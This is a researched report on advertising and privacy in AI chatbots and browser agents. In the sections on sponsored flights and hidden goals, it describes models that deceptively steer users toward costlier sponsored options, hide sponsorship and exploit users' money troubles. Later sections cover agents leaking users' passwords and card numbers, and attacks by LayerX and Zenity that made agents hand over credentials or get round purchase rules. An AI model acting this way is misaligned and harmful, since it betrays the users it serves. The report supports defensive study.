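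Browser extensions can highlight revealing passages before someone sends a message, according to *Beyond PII* (2025), but the extension has to read the message first. These extensions don't help with ads, because users don't write the ads they see. Blocking the ads prevents extensions from collecting them, and a blocker built into the browser can do this without giving another company permission to read every page.

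## Whether personalised AI ads sway people without their noticing

A guess about someone's income or politics can do more harm if a company uses it to influence them without their noticing. This worry assumes both that ads persuade better when a model tailors them to a person and that people don't notice ads within a chatbot's answers. Either claim could be true without the other, and most experiments test only one.

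The major AI companies keep their labelled ads separate from answers, as far as their public documents show. Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed those documents in May for *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. They found this separation in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, though Google can place ads within an overview as well as around it. Lurie and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT also found the ads clearly separate. Experiments with hidden ads therefore show the possible effects of a practice that these companies don't appear to use now.

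### Personal data or better writing

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with ads for an invented phone. In the first, 400 people in the United States each rated one of four one-line ads. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote two of the ads, and people wrote the other two. Each pair included one ad aimed at people high in openness, who like new ideas, and one aimed at people high in neuroticism, who tend to worry. Participants then chose their favourite of the four and took a personality test.

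The model's ads received 51.1% of the choices and the human ads 48.9%, effectively a tie. Tailoring the ads to personality had mixed results. After seeing the model's "openness" ad, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, against 3.69 for everyone else who saw it. For the "neuroticism" ad, the target group scored lower than the others, at 3.77 against 4.15, though that gap could be due to chance. Even the openness result is weak evidence for tailoring, because it compares different people reading the same ad, and people who like new things may be keener on new phones whatever the ad says.

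The second experiment used no personal data. Meguellati and colleagues showed 800 people a human-made ad beside an AI-made one. Both ads had a picture and text and used the same general sales technique. People preferred the AI ad by 59.1% to 40.9%. The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.37, between the usual benchmarks for a small and a medium effect. The AI ads did best when they appealed to experts' authority (63.0%) or the product's popularity (62.5%), and had no real advantage when they urged people to buy before time ran out (51.5%).

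So the clearest gain came from better writing and pictures. Participants described the AI ads as inspiring and professional, and said the images suited the words. But the second experiment also used much newer models than the first, added AI-generated images and let a researcher pick the best version of each AI ad. It shows that AI ads can win without personal data, but it doesn't show that personal data would add nothing. Some earlier studies cited in the paper found that personalised messages work better, while others found little gain over a good generic message.

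Advertisers would also have to guess what these participants revealed in a questionnaire, and Zhu and colleagues found that models still have limited ability to infer personality.

Of the 467 people who correctly identified the AI ad, 235 preferred it and 232 preferred the human one, which is effectively a tie, although according to the paper AI ads kept their lead in this group. Among those who guessed wrong, 71.5% preferred the AI ad. A "made with AI" label might therefore remove much of the advantage, but participants guessed only after choosing, and some may have assumed that the ad they disliked was the AI-made one.

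### Ads woven into answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested whether people notice ads inside a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and had a model sort each conversation into one of 576 topics. The system then picked one of ten products for that topic at random, instead of running an ad auction. The model also built a profile of the user from the chat, with details such as age, job and personality. The system then gave the model the product and the profile and instructed it to work the product subtly into its answer. One participant who wanted help with a cover letter got a draft in which the applicant praised the design software Canva.

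The researchers told 179 people in the United States that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants did four short tasks with it and then used it freely for about three minutes. Each participant used either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 and saw no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. The two models and three ad conditions made six groups of about 30.

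Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn simply because they were popular and trustworthy. Even with the "Sponsored" link, only about half noticed the label (51.7%, according to the slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*). At most four people clicked the link, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the ads, often asking it to remove them. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

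Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more helpful and credible when the answers contained unlabelled ads than when they contained none. Some mistook the ad links for references. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings, but not below those for answers without ads. When the researchers later asked about advertising directly, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. GPT-3.5 inserted ads more clumsily, and one participant described it as "more of a salesperson".

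The groups were so small that modest differences in ratings may be due to chance. The finding that many people missed the ads is more convincing, because the chatbot inserted one whenever the product was even loosely relevant, and occasional ads would probably be harder to spot. But every group with ads received personalised ones, so Tang and colleagues can't determine whether the profiles made any difference.

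### When the chatbot tries to persuade

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both what people chose and what they noticed. They asked 2,012 e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They used five leading models for the chatbot.

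| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot that described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

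Anyone who noticed no promotion has a score of zero in the last column. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. The labels and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, which could be chance. Companies therefore have good reason to keep ads out of answers, since labelling them may do little.

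The models linked a book to what the person had said they liked 65 percentage points more often when the book was sponsored. But people were even more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had cast doubt on the alternatives or described them only briefly. These are correlations, since each model chose its own tactics. The personal details came from the current chat, so a setting that blocks only past chats and stored profiles wouldn't stop this kind of persuasion.

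How much the persuasion hurt anyone is less clear. People in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a $1 bonus instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups with persuasion. Choosing a cheap novel is also a low-stakes decision, and people may be more careful with a loan or a medical treatment.

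### Paying more for a sponsored flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

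The models also responded to clues about the user's wealth, such as their occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well-off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. This personalisation relies on inferred wealth, though it is partly considerate, because the extra cost hurts a rich traveller less. In another test, users asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

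*Just Ask for a Table*, a May 2026 replication, tested ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. These rates fell to 1.0% and 0% when the user's message included a short request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

The instruction to pick the cheapest flight may explain much of the drop in sponsored recommendations. When users instead asked the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser, without mentioning price, the open models still recommended the sponsored flight 20.1% of the time. Asking for the cheapest option is useful for someone who mainly wants a low fare, but the user has to think of asking. It would be less help to someone choosing a fertility clinic, where price is one consideration among many.

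The replication also found that the exact rates depend on which model judges the replies. Different judges counted 47% to 71% of the same replies from the open models as sponsored recommendations. The fall after the added request was large with every judge.

A comparison table is also little use to someone who isn't shopping around. In a test where models had hidden instructions to promote payday lenders to users in financial distress, both OpenAI models did so in all 100 trials. The researchers counted mentions of the lenders automatically, but a manual check suggested that fewer than 2% were warnings against them.

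*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models can use a person's difficulties as a sales argument. In one example, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now". Of 15 models, 14 followed such hidden goals, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to promote the company's preferred option. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted that option in at most 2.1% of replies, so newer models needn't behave this way. The study did not test whether customers acted on the advice.

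### How far disclosure can reach

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the chance that the system recommends a product with the commercial intervention, minus the chance without it. If a chatbot would name a clinic in 10% of its answers without payment but names it in 30% when the clinic pays, the influence is 20 percentage points. Someone reading a single answer can't see that difference, even if the answer has a label.

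Qiu and Mei divide this influence into four tiers. The table applies them to a chat about egg freezing.

| Tier | Invented example | What disclosure could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming a product | The answer recommends a clinic that paid to appear | A label can mark the clinic's name but can't show which clinic it replaced |
| 2. Framing the subject | Clinics pay for answers that stress the risks of waiting and say little about the procedure's limits | There is no single phrase to label, and readers can't see what is missing |
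| 3. Steering the next step | The agent books through a service that pays commission | A label can mark the service but can't restore options that the agent never considered |
| 4. Shaping preferences | Over months, an assistant with memory keeps treating one chain of clinics as the standard | No single chat shows the pattern, so someone would have to compare many |

Most current ads are in the first tier, where labels work best. Even there, Tang's and Salvi's teams both found that people often missed the labels or chose the advertised product anyway. Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly phased out, were a rare real-world example of the third tier. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence that companies use AI to shape preferences over the long term, so the fourth tier is mainly a warning about what they could do.

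Outsiders can also influence answers without paying the AI company. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei cite, doctored web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. An ad label wouldn't apply there, because no one had bought an ad.

### What a browser could detect or label

An ad in its own labelled box is the easiest for a browser to handle, because the browser could make the label more prominent or try to hide the box. An ad written into an answer is harder to separate because it is part of the text. Software can learn to recognise such ads by their wording, and Qiu and Mei cite a detector that did so accurately. But advertisers can change their style to evade detectors, as *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) explains. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that inserts ads by adjusting the probability of each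 word as the model writes. A detector trained on ads inserted in other ways might miss these.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser extension could check conversations for manipulation. Their trained detectors were 79% accurate at identifying replies that exploited a customer's vulnerability, while general-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. But half the replies in these tests were exploitative, and the share would probably be much lower in ordinary use. If one reply in 100 were exploitative, and the detector were right 79% of the time on both kinds of reply, it would give about 26 false warnings for every correct one, and people would soon learn to ignore it. The extension would also have to read private chats.

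Detectors are even worse at identifying whether a company ordered the sales pitch. When the assistant had hidden instructions to conceal its goal, detectors scored 53% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training them on more varied instructions raised the score to 84%. It would therefore be safer for a browser to warn that an answer looks one-sided than to say that a company paid for it.

Browsers may be able to do more about ads that reach agents through outside tools, such as a shopping search. Some of these tools already put ads in the text that a model reads. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, checked 101,363 public servers that offer such tools and found evidence of ads on 579, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they examined were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and the label reaches the user only if the model includes it in its answer. EasyList,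 a standard list for blocking web ads, matched just 4.5% of the ad links, largely because many began on the tool operator's own site or went straight to a shop.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers attach a tag to each ad stating who paid for it, why the user is seeing it and where its link leads. A browser running the agent could then show this information beside the ad, regardless of what the model wrote. Servers would have to tag their ads honestly, but the browser could catch some that don't by checking links for affiliate codes, which earn the tool's operator a commission on sales.

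## What browser assistants have been found to collect and share

A browser assistant must read a page to summarise it, but its user can't easily see how much it reads or where the text goes. Researchers can find out by recording the data that leaves the browser. Most of their detailed evidence concerns extensions and browser agents, with much less on the assistants that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla build into their browsers.

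### Nine extensions on twenty websites

Vekaria and colleagues tested popular Chrome extensions that can answer questions beside Google's search results, chat about a page and summarise it. Their preprint covered ten products, but the version they published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 leaves out Wiseone and covers nine. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft make none of these extensions, as Claburn reported for The Register, though some of the names suggest a famous owner.

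Websites encrypt the data they exchange with a browser, so the team routed Chrome's traffic through a program that could decrypt and record it. They tested each extension on 20 websites. Half were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia. The rest were mostly private pages behind a login, including Gmail, Slack and a university health portal, which the researchers accessed with their own accounts. On each page, they asked the extension for a summary and then asked a question about the content, such as what the patient's diagnosis was.

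An extension can read an encrypted page because the browser decrypts the page to display it and the extension's script runs inside the page. It can also read what someone has typed into a form before they send it. If a person lets an extension read every website, it can read any medical records they open in the browser as well as the news.

The table combines the preprint's results for each product with the published version's main findings on profiles.

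| Extension | Page content it sent | What it sent to analytics companies | Remembered facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpa | Whole pages | Page addresses, to Mixpanel | Within one tab only |
| Copilot | Whole pages | None reported | Versions of the paper differ |
| Merlin | Page text and form entries | Chat identifiers and full questions, to Google | Some, inconsistently |
| MaxAI | Page text | Page addresses, to Mixpanel | Some, inconsistently |
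| ChatGPT for Google | Page text | None reported | Versions of the paper differ |
| Monica | Page text | None reported | Yes, and in a new tab |
| Sider | Page text | Chat identifiers, to Google | Yes, and in a new tab |
| TinaMind | Part of the page | Chat identifiers, to Google | No strong sign |
| Perplexity | Only the page's address | None reported | No strong sign |

Merlin was the only extension that captured form entries. When Vekaria entered a Social Security number on the US tax agency's page for checking a refund, Merlin sent the number to its own servers. Harpa sent the complete code of every page, including health records, grades and private messages, despite the promise on its store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata".

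The extensions missed or garbled card transactions on the Chase bank site and film titles on Netflix because their scripts failed to reach parts of those pages, not because they were designed to protect privacy. An update could let them collect this data accurately.

Perplexity's extension protected private pages by design. It sent the page's address to Perplexity's server, which fetched its own copy. The server wasn't logged in as the user, so it couldn't get the user's medical record. For the same reason, the extension can't summarise the record even when the user wants it to. The address can also reveal something by itself, for example if it leads to a clinic's page on egg freezing.

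HIPAA, the US health privacy law, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover a tool that patients install for themselves. The researchers' claim in the preprint that collecting health records this way violates HIPAA is therefore doubtful.

The developers' declarations in Chrome's store gave users little warning of what the extensions collected. The preprint lists only two of the nine extensions, Sider and Harpa, as having declared that they collected website content, but Merlin, Monica, MaxAI and ChatGPT for Google also collected page text. Perplexity declared that it collected no data, but it sent page addresses and users' questions.

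Google Analytics and Mixpanel help companies see how people use their products. The chat identifiers that Sider, Merlin and TinaMind sent to Google could link several events from the same conversation without revealing its text. Merlin also sent users' questions, so if someone asked it about egg freezing, Google Analytics would receive that question. Mixpanel also sells a tool that replays a user's actions on screen, but the paper describes only simpler records from Harpa and MaxAI, such as a page view or a chat question. The team did not trace any ads back to this data.

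None of the extensions tracked scrolling or clicks when the user wasn't using them. But Sider and Copilot started automatically whenever someone searched on Google, so a user could send them a query without meaning to.

### Whether the extensions built profiles

For a second test, the team posed as a rich man from Southern California, born in 1989, who loved horses. They revealed these facts to each extension in three ways: by stating them in searches, by visiting ten pages that hinted at them, and by asking for summaries of those pages. They then asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?", first in the same tab and then in a new one. Finally, they asked for three holiday activities to see whether the extension would suggest horse riding. They ran each test three times and used the majority answer.

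In the published version, Vekaria and colleagues report that Monica and Sider remembered all five facts (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) and used them in both tabs. In the preprint, they had put ChatGPT for Google and Copilot in the same group.

In the preprint's tests, Monica and Sider recognised all five facts after searches that stated them outright. But they also answered "yes" to the questions about age and horses in a control test with no facts provided, and merely visiting the ten pages produced the same answers as the control. Merlin and MaxAI seemed to pick up one or two facts from browsing, though not consistently. So there is good evidence that some extensions retain what users tell them, but little evidence that they build profiles from browsing.

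An extension that answers "no" may still have stored the facts. Recorded traffic shows only what enters and leaves the browser, not whether the operator deletes a page after answering, trains a model on it or sells it. The researchers also couldn't observe the requests that most of these operators pass from their own servers to another company's model. They deleted their chat histories between tests but acknowledged that the servers might have kept copies.

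All of this testing took place before mid-2025, when several of the extensions still used GPT-4o mini, so the products may behave differently now.

### Details that agents give to websites

An agent can pass personal data to the sites it visits as well as to its operator. For *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues ran 15 tests on eight agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Google's Project Mariner prototype. They counted a problem only if someone using the underlying browser directly would have avoided it.

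Seven of the 30 problems found were simply that an agent required a model on a company's servers. Only one agent, Browser Use, could also run with a model on the user's device.

The researchers tested what the agents would disclose by inventing a user called Sarah and giving the agents her details through channels such as an earlier chat message. They then asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes in an online shop they had built. One product page showed the price but offered a discount for personal details, and another hid the price until the visitor entered them.

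Claude for Chrome disclosed Sarah's age and postcode, and only when the page didn't show the price. Browserbase's Director and Claude Computer Use, which controls a whole desktop, disclosed far more, including her password, race and sexual orientation, whether or not the page showed the price. Director also entered her credit card number. ChatGPT Agent once submitted a postcode it had worked out from its own internet address. Otherwise, the agents that kept her details private mostly typed placeholders such as "test@example.com" or reported that they couldn't get the price.

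An agent that gives out its user's email address in exchange for a discount isn't always acting against the user's wishes, since some people would happily make that trade. But probably no one would want to reveal their sexual orientation to see the price of a shoe.

Only Comet blocked more than an ordinary copy of Chrome. It blocked every analytics and error-monitoring script on the test page, as well as cookie banners. Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies in at least one test. None sent an opt-out signal, so someone who had turned on Global Privacy Control in their own browser could lose its protection by giving a task to an agent that runs elsewhere.

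Agents can also reveal information about their users through their behaviour, such as what they click. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* found that, across 1,080 test runs on Amazon and eBay, agents disclosed more this way than through the text they entered. For example, an agent with information about its user's fertility treatment might browse the shop's fertility section when she only asked for a dressing gown.

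Instructions to protect the user's privacy weren't enough to stop this. Removing details that the task didn't require unexpectedly raised the agents' success rate by up to 17.9%. Brave has a commercial interest in privacy, but if the result holds more widely, operators could give agents less personal data without making them less useful.

### What the companies say they keep

OpenAI said its Atlas browser was not supposed to remember medical records, addresses, passwords or financial information. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tested it and found a memory about registering for "sexual and reproductive health services via Planned Parenthood Direct". It had also stored a real doctor's name, according to a Washington Post article copied in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) reported that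 prosecutors in US states that restrict abortion have used searches for such services as evidence.

The note about registering for a service would reveal much the same thing as a medical record to anyone who obtained it, though OpenAI could argue that it isn't one. This was one person's test in the week after Atlas launched, so we can't infer from it how often the browser stored memories like this.

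OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a guide to the browser's privacy controls, describes a separate setting, "Include web browsing", that determined whether the company could train models on pages the user visited. The setting was off by default and available only to people who already allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. An outsider couldn't check whether OpenAI honored the setting by recording traffic, because the text of a page goes to OpenAI's servers whenever ChatGPT answers a question about it, whether the setting is on or off.

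Retention is just as hard to check, because a recording can't show whether Google deletes Gemini chats on schedule or whether OpenAI really keeps no separate, complete record of what its Chrome extension does.

Ukani and colleagues found that Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director all kept some browsing data, such as cookies, between tasks. Director was the only one that neither told users about this data nor let them delete it. The central allegation in the Comet lawsuit is that the browser sends Perplexity the address of every page a user visits, even when history is off. Researchers could test this by recording the browser's traffic, where those addresses would appear.

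*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Perplexity has disclosed little about the safety of its Comet browser. It also lists no documented third-party testing, although Ukani and colleagues had run privacy tests on Comet a few months earlier.

Outside researchers have examined what the assistants in Chrome, Edge and Firefox can access more than what they collect. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested which pages an assistant can reach in seven AI browsers, including these three, but did not measure what the assistant's operator stores.

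### Trackers on chatbots' own websites

People who use a chatbot's website instead of a browser assistant may still share their conversations with trackers. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from 20 chatbot services. During a single ordinary chat, 17 shared information with at least one third party, according to PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks*. Some may have shared little more than a record of the visit, but three sent readable text from the chat to Microsoft Clarity, which lets website owners replay visits.

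*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and phone apps of nine services. Several sent chat titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties, often with a lasting identifier that could connect them to a particular user. A chatbot usually writes the title based on the first question, so a title such as "Egg freezing costs at 38" reveals most of what the user asked. Some services also gave each chat a link that anyone could open without logging in, so a tracker that received the link could access the entire conversation. The researchers reported their findings to the companies and to European data protection authorities.

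These leaks don't depend on how a company matches ads to chats. A company could keep its promise never to show conversations to advertisers and still have an analytics script on its website that reveals the topics of those conversations.

### Extensions that harvest chats

The free extension Urban VPN Proxy offered more private browsing, but the security firm Koi found that it also copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The copying began with an automatic update on 9 July 2025 and continued when the VPN was off. Users could stop it only by removing the extension.

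When someone opened a chatbot's site, the Urban VPN extension inserted a script that replaced the browser functions the page used to send and receive data. Every prompt and reply then passed through the script, which captured the text, the time and an identifier for the chat. Another part of the extension sent this data to Urban VPN's servers. Encryption did not prevent this, because the script handled each prompt before the browser encrypted it and each reply after the browser decrypted it.

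Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher, one of them an ad blocker. The four products had more than 8 million users across the Chrome and Edge stores, though some of those users may never have used a chatbot. Seven of the eight store listings carried a "Featured" badge. Google says its team reviews every extension before giving it the badge.

Koi sells software that detects risky extensions, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Urban VPN's privacy policy supports much of Koi's account. In the policy, the company said it collected AI prompts and answers, and added, "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." It also said it shared browsing data with its affiliate BiScience, which Koi describes as a data broker. Chrome's store rules forbid developers from transferring user data to data brokers.

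New users saw a consent screen that mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the monitoring as protection. People who had installed the extension before the July update never saw that version of the screen.

Criminals also use the popularity of AI tools to get people to install harmful extensions. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) analyses 29 extensions that either stole data or redirected users to other sites. One of them, Supersonic AI, offered to summarise emails and write replies in Gmail and Outlook, and took sensitive data from the open mailbox page. An email assistant needs to read email, so Supersonic AI's request for access would not have seemed suspicious.

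### What the browser could have blocked

Browsers could have prevented some of this collection, but mostly before the data reached a company's server.

| What happened | Could the browser have blocked it? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot sites sent titles and prompts to trackers | Yes, if it blocked those trackers, but not if the chatbot company sent the data from its own servers |
| Merlin sent questions to Google Analytics | Yes, if it filtered traffic from extensions as well as from web pages |
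| Extensions read private pages and form entries | Partly, by limiting which sites and fields they could read |
| Urban VPN copied chats | Yes, by keeping it off chatbot sites |
| Agents gave personal details to a shop | Partly, by asking the user before an agent entered them |
| Atlas stored a sensitive memory | Only by stopping ChatGPT from reading the page in the first place |
| An operator keeps pages or trains on them | No, once the operator has received them |

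Merlin sent its questions to Google from its background script, which runs outside any web page, so a tracker blocker that checks only traffic from pages would have missed them.

Chrome lets users restrict an extension to chosen sites, or allow it to read a page only after they click its icon. Either setting could have stopped Urban VPN from reading ChatGPT pages, but someone who had installed it for privacy had little reason to think of restricting it. The click setting would have offered less protection from Merlin, because the researchers deliberately used it on the tax page and it collected the form entry along with everything else. A browser could hide form fields from extensions by default, though it would need an exception for password managers.

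Google and Microsoft also run the extension stores, where they could reject an extension or update before it reaches anyone. Vekaria said there was "no strict vetting process" for these assistants. According to the university's account of the work, Vekaria and colleagues suggest that stores add privacy labels, browsers offer on-device models, and developers stop collection on pages containing words such as "cancer". A word list would be easy to build, but it would stop the assistant from reading a news article about cancer research and could miss a test result that used only medical abbreviations.

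## Whether websites stay separated when an assistant reads them all

An extension that copies a hospital page exposes what is on that page. An agent signed in to several sites can also move data from one to another, which browsers have stopped websites from doing since 1995.

The same-origin policy stops code on a clinic's page from reading a webmail page, but it doesn't stop a user from copying a sentence from an email and pasting it into the clinic's form. The browser treats an agent's actions like the user's, so the policy also doesn't stop an agent from reading the email with the user's login and later typing some of it into the form.

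Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, argue that software should be judged by whether the user authorised it to move data between origins. They count an unauthorised transfer as a violation even if the agent made a mistake.

A model can easily mistake a page's content for instructions because it has no firm line between the two. A browser can display a comment as text without running it as code, but a model receives the comment in the same context as the user's request. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the comment but doesn't rule it out. The agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page, since it should follow some, such as "fill in the fields marked with a star."

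### What seven browsers allowed

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in late January and early February for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, which they presented at the Agents in the Wild workshop in April. They used test pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she likes, and asked each assistant what it could read and whether it would type into a page.

| Assistant | Reads material embedded from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into pages when asked | Uses past chats in other tabs |
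|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
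| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet all met the conditions for a cross-site attack, because each could both read another site's content inside a page and type. An attacker would still need a working prompt injection.

The researchers demonstrated the theft only on Atlas. They got Atlas to copy text from an outer page to a page embedded in it, and from the embedded page to the outer one. Stealing from the outer page is the more realistic threat, since a hostile ad might appear inside a webmail page, while many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them.

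They did not find a working injection for the other three, but they didn't try to develop sophisticated ones. In their basic test, the user told the assistant to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas's agent complied and the other three refused. A real victim wouldn't give that order, so this test alone is weak evidence of how Atlas would treat an instruction its user didn't know about.

Browsers that gave their assistants fewer permissions were generally safer, which is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone choosing one. Firefox's assistant received only a page's main text, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. The text didn't mention that the page contained material from elsewhere. Even an attacker who completely fooled the model couldn't make it reveal that material, because the model had never received it. A model's refusals are less dependable. In early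 experiments, Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included embedded material, but it later stopped, which suggests that its training rather than the browser's design was keeping the material out.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner inferred this ranking from what the assistants could do, without counting successful attacks. Microsoft partly funded the work, and its Edge browser ranked among the more restrictive. But the reasoning is sound, and not every finding favored Edge, since its assistant, Copilot, was the only one that freely read tabs from different sites.

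The safer assistants were also less capable. Firefox's assistant couldn't have booked the fertility clinic appointment, and companies are under pressure to offer agents that can do such tasks. Copilot replied to the researchers that it couldn't control page elements, but by the summer other researchers were demonstrating attacks that made Edge's agent take actions.

In advice published with the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly cautioned against Claude for Chrome because it can run its own code inside any page it can reach. Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks, which limits where that code could do damage.

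Brave, Google and Microsoft discussed the findings with the researchers. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt-injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Mozilla hadn't replied, according to the University of Washington. Kohlbrenner concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public."

### False information in an assistant's memory

Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked. It listed seven, gathered from past conversations and pages on different sites. The answer was correct, but it meant text from one site could influence what the assistant later said about another.

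An attacker could exploit this through memory poisoning, which means getting false or harmful information into an assistant's memory. Suppose the woman in the clinic example visits a fake copy of the clinic's site, and the assistant warns her that it looks suspicious. A month later she asks for the clinic's phone number. If the assistant stored the fake site's number but not its warning, she may call a criminal. A false number that the assistant reads is enough for this attack, even if the page contains no hidden instructions.

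An assistant's memory might also preserve an attacker's instructions. Roesner said that some agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were revising and compressing their memories. A model that would reject a command on a web page might accept it later if the stored version no longer shows where it came from. The researchers observed the mixing but did not carry out such an attack, and the assistants' memory was sometimes too muddled to be much use to an attacker.

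The security company Zenity demonstrated a related method in August, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Zenity planted false entries in a browser's history, and the assistant later treated them as facts about the user. The entries stay until someone deletes the history.

Keeping a separate memory for each site would prevent much of this, but it would also stop an assistant from using a date from an email to book an appointment. A browser could instead record where each memory came from and show the source when the assistant uses that memory.

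### Attacks demonstrated by security companies

LayerX, a browser security company, tested six tools: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller AI browsers called Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. It built a web page, presented as a game, that gradually led the agents to act as if normal rules didn't apply. All six agents then fetched login credentials from a site where the user was signed in and gave them to the page. None identified this as a breach of its safety rules.

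The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had prepared. The company doesn't report how many attempts it made, so we know that the attack can work on each product but not how often.

LayerX notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported the work on 24 June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies never replied.

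In one demonstration by Zenity, a comment planted on a social network led Atlas to send phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. In another, a user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, and it sent the contents of the inbox to an attacker and shared the user's Google Drive files. Each time, the user made an ordinary request and did not have to click anything suspicious.

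Atlas's rules stopped it from completing a purchase on Amazon, so it requested the order through Amazon's own shopping assistant. A rule against one action may therefore fail if another company's agent can perform it. Browser makers also rely on user approval, but according to Notebookcheck, the attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks the user before acting. Neither account makes clear what the user approved, so we can't tell whether the approval requests were misleading or the attack bypassed them.

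Zenity first demonstrated this kind of attack on Comet in March, and by August it had extended it to the assistants in Chrome and Edge. Some companies issued patches, while others said the products were working as intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files on the computer, but Zenity got around the fix twice. Anthropic classified the report on Claude as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged the report on Atlas, but there was no simple patch because the attack used the agent's normal ability to read a page on one site and act on another.

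Both security companies profit from concern about AI browsers. LayerX, which Akamai has acquired, sells a browser extension that lets employers monitor how staff use AI, including entire conversations. Its recommendations, such as restricting what agents can access, favour products like its own. However, the university researchers, who had no such product to sell, reached much the same conclusion about Atlas, Claude and Comet.

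### Taking over the assistant with an extension

An attacker may be able to control a browser's assistant without persuading the model. The security company Forever Security found that a malicious extension could pose as the operator's own web page and give the assistant orders directly. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), the technique, which the company calls BragJack, worked in five products and needed only two common permissions.

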